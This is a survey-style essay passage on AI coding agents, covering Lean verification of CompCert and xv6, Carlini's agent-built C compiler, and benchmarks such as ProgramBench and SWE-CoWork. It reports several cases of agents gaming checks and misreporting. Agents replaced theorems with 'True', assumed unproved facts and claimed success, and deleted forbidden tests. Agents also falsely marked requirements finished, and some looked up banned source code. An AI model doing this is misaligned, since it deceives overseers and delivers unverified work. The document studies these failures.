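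Whole projects remain difficult to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) translated 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 projects. No agent tested could do this for ten of the 43. Agents could make some proofs easier by writing a simpler program than the original, but on the harder projects their rewrites broke proofs in other files.

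### From mathematics to software

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, including a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *CompCert4Lean*). The length of a proof about software is unlikely to stop models that can write such proofs.

Ganguly and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between proving mathematical theorems and proving statements about programs. EasyProver solved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, which is based on a university mathematics contest. The researchers then had agents write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated these into Lean with an automatic tool, and had another agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7 per cent). It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1 per cent) and worst on explicit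 contracts (31.0 per cent). Each statement had a limit of 30 minutes, and some of the unproved ones may be false, so the drop doesn't reflect difficulty alone.

Proving a program correct takes work that contest problems don't require. The proof must show that no addition in the translated Rust can overflow and no array access can fail. For `average`, this requires proving a bound on the sum to show that it fits in 64 bits, although the bound doesn't affect the answer.

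Definitions also matter more than they do for a famous open problem, which usually comes with settled ones. In a software project somebody has to choose them, and a poor choice can make hundreds of proofs harder. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says the most frustrating part of using Lean is finding that an earlier decision blocks a proof, then having to rewrite definitions and everything that depends on them. In Ye and colleagues' tests, agents tended to work on one specification at a time instead of building lemmas that several proofs could share.

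### Verified software written by agents

In February 2026, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, asked in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* whether AI could prove that the C compiler written by Carlini's agents was correct. He answered "Not yet". A month later, he reported in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten agents had built and verified a small programming language in a weekend. He wrote none of its roughly 7,400 lines of Lean.

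Larger projects followed. Wang and colleagues ported CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching.

| Software | Size | What the proofs cover | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp's security software | 77,700 lines of Ada | No run-time errors; full correctness for a few parts | Direction and review, about 16 hours for three of the modules |
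| CompCert in Lean | 392,000 lines of Lean | Compiled programs behave as the C source allows | 1,071 messages over six weeks, three with technical direction |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Console output for a set of commands, and the kernel's own safety | The overall plan and most of the key abstractions, over 102 days |

The agents needed little technical help with CompCert, partly because they could follow the existing Rocq proof. The first version of that proof took about three person-years. But GPT-6 Astra then worked on the Lean compiler for 24 active hours without human input and added three new optimisations with their proofs. On average, 29 small programs ran in 11.7 per cent less time when compiled with the result than with the original CompCert. The same model reduced the time by only 2.3 per cent when it worked on the Rocq version. This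 suggests that skill with Lean is useful for software, though with one run in each language, luck may explain some of the difference.

The proof about xv6 was new, and the researchers had to do much more. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at proving individual functions correct but poor at inventing abstractions. For the file system, the agents reasoned directly about the contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories as separate concepts. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

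Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the executable itself, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. Their top theorem states, for example, that after a user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, too many links to the same file made a counter overflow to a negative number, like the sum in `average`, and removing a link then crashed the system. The proof also relies on a formal model of the processor, and the official model also had a bug.

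Both of these theorems share a weakness with the incomplete specification for sorting. The one about xv6 limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a silent system would satisfy it. The compiler theorem applies only when compilation succeeds:

if compile(p) = OK(a), then every behaviour of a is one that p allows

Here p is a C program without undefined behaviour and a is the resulting assembly code. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so both teams also ran their software. The compiler passed all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's suite and compiled large programs such as the database SQLite.

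### Who checks the specification

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argued that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of code. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and several studies found that most of their comments concern style and small improvements. When agents write the code, reviewers can't keep up and tend to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Monperrus proposed that independent agents review every change, and that people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

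The paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence is SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents fix bugs, not how well they judge changes. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, so passing tests doesn't make review redundant. Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

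Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't inspect their 1.6 million lines of Rocq, because Rocq checks every step of a proof. They could also be less careful with most of the intermediate specifications, since an error there would make the final proof fail. To know what they proved, a person has to read the top theorem and the model of the machine.

Agents have also found specification errors that people missed. Sosso and colleagues' agents identified the 80 faulty references in CLEVER, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In the CompCert port, the translating agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which is trivial to prove, so the project still built without errors. Other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source and caught all of these replacements in their first audit. Auditing and repairing the definitions and statements used 59 per cent of the project's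 recorded tokens, about twice as many as the proofs.

The opposing view is that a person must still judge what the proof is about. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, when this makes the proof compile. It concludes that a human expert should own the specification. Philipp's experience is consistent with this view. When an agent couldn't prove some facts, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it, but the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead.

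*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified programs to check the answers of automatic solvers. In every faulty case it lists, the agent's own checks had passed. Independent review, differential testing and mutation testing (which plants faults to see whether the checks detect them) exposed the errors.

These cases are good evidence that an agent shouldn't approve its own work. They are weaker evidence that the reviewer has to be human, because other agents and automatic tests found many of the faults. For instance, a test against OpenSSH revealed Philipp's swapped SSH fields.

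The case for involving a person is stronger when the written request leaves unclear what the program should do. Besides the 80 faulty references, Sosso and colleagues found 13 CLEVER tasks whose descriptions could reasonably be read in more than one way. An agent can point out the ambiguity, but it can't tell from the description which reading the user wants. Monperrus's own exceptions include changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given.

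A person can also fail to notice that a theorem leaves out something they want. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed they had proved that xv6's files were safe in a crash, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long project document they hadn't fully read. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished, and they then had the proof completed.

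How much human judgment a specification needs depends on the task. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a translation of 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean with about two person-days of effort. People defined once what counts as a correct translation, and a program applied that definition to every statement. This works because the original text fixes what each translation should mean. A new program has no original to compare it with, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether sorting students by mark should keep those with equal marks in their original order.

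## Building and delivering whole programs without a person in the loop

In end-to-end delivery, an agent designs, writes, builds and tests a program, then hands over a version that works for its user, without anyone correcting the agent along the way. The agent also makes the decisions that the request leaves open. For a program that sorts students by mark, there are only a few, such as how to order students with equal marks, but a compiler or a booking system involves hundreds.

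SWE-bench tasks are much less demanding than building a whole program, because the project's developers have already chosen the language, libraries and file layout. An agent that starts with an empty folder has to make these choices itself and build on them for the rest of the project. It also decides when the work is finished.

### A C compiler for $20,000

The C compiler that Carlini tested against GCC began as an experiment in building a whole program without a person in the loop. In early 2026 he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write it from scratch in Rust, without internet access. He wanted it to be compatible with GCC and able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified some of the design and left the details to the agents.

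The harness was an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each agent worked in its own container, and no agent was in charge:

1. The agent picks a task and claims it by writing a small file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git, the program that combines their work, makes the second one choose again.
2. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' changes with its own and uploads the result.
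3. It deletes the file, and the harness starts a new session with an empty history.

Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on progress and failed attempts in the project's files. One agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that stops all running bash processes.

After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. They had read 2 billion tokens and generated 140 million. The compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that starts on x86 (the processors from Intel and AMD), ARM and RISC-V. It also compiled SQLite, the video program FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

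The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The small programs in those suites had therefore left much of what a working compiler needs untested.

The Opus 4.6 compiler had gaps too:

- An x86 machine starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux needs a piece of code for it that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for this part. It needs no such help on ARM or RISC-V.
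- The agents' own assembler and linker were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video.
- The machine code it produces is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off.
- It fails to build some projects, so nobody could simply substitute it for GCC.

Carlini tried hard to get several of these fixed and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

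### What the person contributed

Nobody watched the agents as they worked, but Carlini put most of his effort into the environment they worked in. He found good compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built open-source projects with the new compiler. When he noticed a recurring mistake, he designed a test for it. Late in the project he added automatic checks to keep out changes that broke existing features. He also came up with the comparison with GCC.

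He also adapted the tests to the agents' limited context windows. The tests printed a few lines per run and wrote the details to a log, with the word ERROR on the same line as the reason so that a simple search would find it. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so a fast option ran a sample of 1 or 10 per cent. Each agent always ran the same sample, but the samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

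No person wrote, compiled or repaired the code in this project, but a person was very active in deciding what counted as progress. A C compiler also suits this arrangement because the language has a written standard and large public test suites, and GCC can supply the right answer for almost any input. A company's booking system usually has none of these.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code. In the extracts that Willison (2026) published in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation", of the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and he was impressed by that. But he thought several design choices served to pass tests where a human designer would have built a general abstraction. If he is right, this may be part of the reason the last features were so hard to add,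 because a design that closely fits existing tests can need rebuilding to pass new ones.

Lattner also asked where learning ends and copying begins when a system trained on public code reproduces familiar structures. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't resolve this, because its training data presumably included the source code of existing compilers.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

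*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can rebuild a whole program, using 200 open-source programs that range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent gets the executable and its documentation, and must write source code and a build script, in any language, for a program that behaves the same way. It can run the executable but can't read or decompile it. In trials with internet access, some models broke the rules by looking up the original source, so the researchers keep the agents offline.

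Suppose the original is the C version of `average`, changed to take its marks from the command line. The agent enters 70, 80 and 90 and gets 80. It enters 3 and 4 and gets 3, so the program must discard fractions. A faithful copy also has to print −147,483,648 for two marks of 2,000,000,000, because the hidden tests record what the original does, including its mistakes. An agent that never tries large numbers won't discover this, and it will fail the test if it writes a correct average in Python.

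Another agent, which could see the source code, wrote the hidden tests. There are 248,853 of them, with a median of 770 per program. The researchers discarded tests that the original program failed and tests that a dummy program could pass. On a sample of 100 projects, the hidden tests ran an average of 79.7 per cent of the source lines, compared with 56.8 per cent for the developers' own tests.

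In the paper, from May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the programs. Within a week, Yang and colleagues' *ProgramBench* website (2026) listed the first complete success, by GPT 5.5. That model's results depended heavily on how much reasoning it was set to do:

| GPT 5.5 setting | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Programs with all tests passed |
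|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5% | 0 |
| High | 5.0% | 1 |
| Extra high | 13.5% | 1 |

Some models stopped very early. GPT 5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit, and in 39.5 per cent of runs never changed a file after writing it. Across all nine models, the agent voluntarily submitted its work before the six-hour limit in 98.1 per cent of runs. The poor scores in May therefore reflect a habit of finishing too soon as well as a lack of skill.

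By October the picture had changed a great deal. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives results for the same 200 programs, with the same harness and the same limits on time and steps. The last column below is the total cost of all 200 attempts divided by the number of programs completed:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Programs with at least 95% | Programs with all tests | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed program |
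|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 | 37 | $68.05 | $368 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.7% | 107 | 14 | $58.52 | $836 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 | 11 | $11.57 | $210 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 | 6 | $2.87 | $96 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 | 5 | $17.66 | $706 |

Over five months, the best result rose from 6 programs to 130 at the 95 per cent level, and from none to 37 for complete copies. The harness stayed the same, so most of that rise must come from the models and their settings. GPT-6.1 Sol seems cheap per completed program, but the six it completed were probably among the easiest, and spending more on it wouldn't necessarily produce the other 31 that Claude Opus 5.5 completed.

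### Why 99 per cent can be far from finished

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 1.6 points in the average share of tests passed, yet one completed more than three times as many programs as the other. A little arithmetic makes this less surprising. If a program has n tests and passes each with probability p, independently of the rest, it passes them all with probability

pⁿ

For the median of 770 tests, this gives:

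| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 770 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 93% |

Between the first two rows, the average score rises by less than one point, while the chance of a complete copy rises from almost zero to nearly one half. Most of the progress on the strict score comes at the end, after the average has almost stopped rising.

Real tests are not independent. If an agent forgets one option, every test that uses it fails, and if it gets the option right, they may all pass. If the 770 tests formed 77 groups of ten, with the tests in each group always passing or failing together, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of passing, the program would pass every test 46 per cent of the time. Its average score would still be 99 per cent. Clustering must be strong in practice, because Claude Opus 5.5 completed 37 of the 200 programs with an average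 score of 87 per cent. With independent tests, that average would have given it essentially no chance of completing a program of median size.

The strict score doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are. Two copies of `average` might each fail a single test, one because it words an error message differently from the original and the other because it gives wrong results for negative marks. A user might never notice the first difference but could lose money because of the second. Both copies still get the same strict score as an empty file.

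The website's argument for the strict score is that averages make the model look better than it is. Every program's tests include trivial ones, such as whether it responds to a request for help. The largest test suites contain nearly 15,000 tests, so a copy that passes 99 per cent of one could still fail about 150. This is a good reason not to rely on the average, but a less convincing reason to ignore the middle column of the October table, since a copy that passes 95 per cent of the tests may already be useful to somebody who needs only the common functions. For a database or a compression tool that other software depends on, I would want the strict figure, because a failure could lose data.

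### Whether the hidden tests are fair

A strict score is very sensitive to bad tests. If one test in 1,000 checks for something that no agent could reasonably discover, a program with 770 tests has a 54 per cent chance of having at least one such test, in which case no agent could be expected to complete it.

Yang and colleagues looked for this problem and found that none of the tests for the 200 programs used an option missing from the program's own documentation. They also argue that every task is solvable because the original program passes its own tests and the agent can run it on any input. But the original would still pass if it treated one particular input in a special way that nothing hints at, and an agent would have no reason to try that input. The 37 completed programs show that at least those test suites can be passed, but it is unknown how many of the others can be. The results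 also don't include human programmers, so they don't show how many of these programs a person could copy exactly in six hours.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* responds to faults of this sort with a new set of 50 tasks. Its developers audited the original and name four weaknesses:

- duplicate tests, which reward the same behaviour several times
- defects in the environment the agent works in
- ways to earn points without rebuilding the program
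- unfair requirements

Duplicate tests distort the average score, because an easy function with 50 near-identical tests counts for more than a hard one with two. They barely affect the strict score, since a program that passes a test will also pass its copy. A single unfair requirement is enough to prevent a complete success, but it barely changes an average over 770 tests.

To build the new set, Vetto has five models explore each program in up to 15 independent attempts, then merges tests that check the same thing. Other agents look for leaks and try to cheat, and people make the final decision on each task. As in Carlini's project, people spend their time on the checks.

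Memorization may also distort the results. All 200 programs are public, and Yang and colleagues treat it as certain that the models were trained on them. To test whether this helps, they barred agents from using the original program's language. Both Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by 4.2 per cent each, and the others barely changed. A model that was mainly reproducing memorized source code should have done worse, so memorization can't explain much of the overall result in May. It may explain more of the October result, for which nobody has published the same comparison.

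### What the code looks like inside

The number of files in a program matters to people who have to change it later, though not to those who only run it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the originals with the copies that passed at least 75 per cent of their tests. The copies had medians of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 39 functions where the originals had 133, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten where they had 63, each about 60 per cent longer than a human-written one.

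Shorter code isn't necessarily worse. Some of these copies were short because they lacked features, but others were short because the agent chose Python, which needs fewer lines than C. But putting nearly everything in one file makes later changes harder, because a programmer can't tell from the structure which parts depend on each other.

The agents in Carlini's project kept extending their own code, and they often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the compiler. He gave one agent the permanent job of merging duplicates and another the job of criticising the design as a Rust programmer would and restructuring it. He judged the resulting code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's, and by the end new features frequently broke old ones. Human projects usually take years to deteriorate in this way. This one took two weeks, although the agents also wrote several years' worth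 of code in that time.

### Requirements that other people hold

In ProgramBench, the original program is a complete and consistent source of requirements for the agent. In a company, the requirements are spread over colleagues, documents and old conversations. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a company. The agent joins 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs to know, and receives a short handover text, a project board and chat histories. It has eight hours to find out what to build, build it in a real open-source project and write a note on what it has finished. Private tests then check the result.

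There are 101 assignments, and they are large. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the reference solution adds an average of nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files, and the important requirements are typically spread over six colleagues. The best three of the eleven models scored as follows:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed, of 101 |
|---|---|---|
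| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages at all and learned about 2 per cent of what they knew.

To test whether poor communication explained the low completion rate, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but neither completed any more assignments. The counts are so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but better questions alone would clearly not have solved the problem.

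In the detailed records of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, 93 per cent of its first questions about a task went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it did not go back to the colleague in 153 of the 450 cases where it was asked to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56 per cent concerned one that the agent had seen but implemented wrongly or not at all. In 49 runs it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished.

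Most of these failures have little to do with programming skill. An agent that can write a compiler can also keep a list of open questions and check it before finishing. Carlini's agents kept such notes because he told them to, and a harness could require the same here. It is unclear whether that would raise the completion rate much, since more than half of the traceable failures came after the agent had the information.

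The errors in the handover notes are the most worrying result for a user. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31 per cent) failed their tests. At that rate, if failures were independent, a note listing ten finished requirements would be entirely correct about 2 per cent of the time. Agents also changed or deleted tests in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade it.

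The simulation has limits. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, and real ones might be more forthcoming or much less so. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, so some of the causes may be wrong. And few companies would let a new employee deliver a change to 60 files in a single step without a review partway through. A review after the first hour would probably have caught some of the forgotten questions and would be a sensible way to use these agents, but it would put a person back in the loop.

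### Private code and unfamiliar projects

The projects in SWE-CoWork are public too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids the problem of memorisation by using private code licensed from companies. The tasks include billing, calculating taxes and moving customers from one system to another, often across several services. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best and solved 38.8 per cent. This is well below the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation may account for part of the gap, but the tasks are also bigger. There are only ten tasks, so one that suits a particular model can move its score by ten points. Each of the eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times, making 640 attempts in total.

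GPT-6 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.1 on Real-SWE, but scored much higher than it in Pigott (2026), *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with 63.7 per cent against 46.5. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 per cent. The 100 tasks come from practising engineers and concern large public projects. The typical request has 148 words, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. The scores include partial credit, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Requiring five full successes is a severe standard, because a model that succeeds 87 per cent of the time would meet it only about half the time, but it is the right standard for anybody who plans to delegate work without checking the result. The selection also favoured tasks that are difficult for current models, so they should do better on ordinary requests.

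Some changes require edits to more than one project. Suppose an agent changes `average`, a library function, to return a `double`, while a separate program that uses it still declares that it returns an `int`. Both projects compile and link, but the program prints nonsense. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests 171 real changes that work only if an agent edits several projects consistently. GPT-6.1 Sol got 58.5 per cent right on the first attempt. The most common failure, at 44.2 per cent, was inconsistency between the projects, which tests that cover only one project would miss.

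Passing the tests may also leave work for the person who receives the code. For the agents whose working code nobody could use without changes, METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that fixing one change would have taken an average of 42 minutes, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the human-written tests. Those agents are old by now. A more recent attempt to measure the same thing is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in which maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one gets zero. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in such comparisons. Larger tasks seem to separate the models more clearly:

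| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The reference solutions in the second version change 89 per cent more lines on average. Grok 4.7 was seven points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the first version and 17 behind on the second. The second version's criteria are also stricter, so the larger changes may not be the only reason the gap widened.

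The gap between partial and complete success also appears in fairly narrow work. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports on a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, in which agents connect software to its payment service. The average score was 78.1 per cent, but 29.4 per cent of runs passed every required check. Software that passes most of the checks may still charge a customer twice.

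### Programs with no original to copy

Agents do far better at building some new programs than at building those in ProgramBench. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the best score on Vibe Code Bench, where models build web applications from written descriptions, rose from under 20 per cent to 90.35 per cent in six months. Claude Fable 5, the model with the 90.35 per cent score, completed only 2 per cent of the programs in ProgramBench.

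Both results can be right. A new web application doesn't have to match an existing program in every detail, so many different programs would satisfy the description, and models have been trained on many similar applications. Most people who want software don't need an exact copy of anything and will accept any reasonable choice on the points they left open. Making an exact copy is the better test for replacing a program that others already rely on.

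A competition measures the quality of programs without a list of required behaviours. In McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, each model has one hour to write a C++ program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its score is the share of games the program wins against human-written programs. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its program won only 7 per cent of its games against the three strongest opponents. An hour is very little time to write such a program, so the low win rate reflects the difficulty of the task more than a limit on the model's ability.

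The models could play practice games during that hour, and the strongest predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the seven best opponents. This resembles Carlini's use of real projects as tests, because a strong opponent keeps exposing faults after a weak opponent or an easy test suite would have stopped. The practice may not have caused all of the improvement, since a better model may also be quicker to write a program worth practising with.
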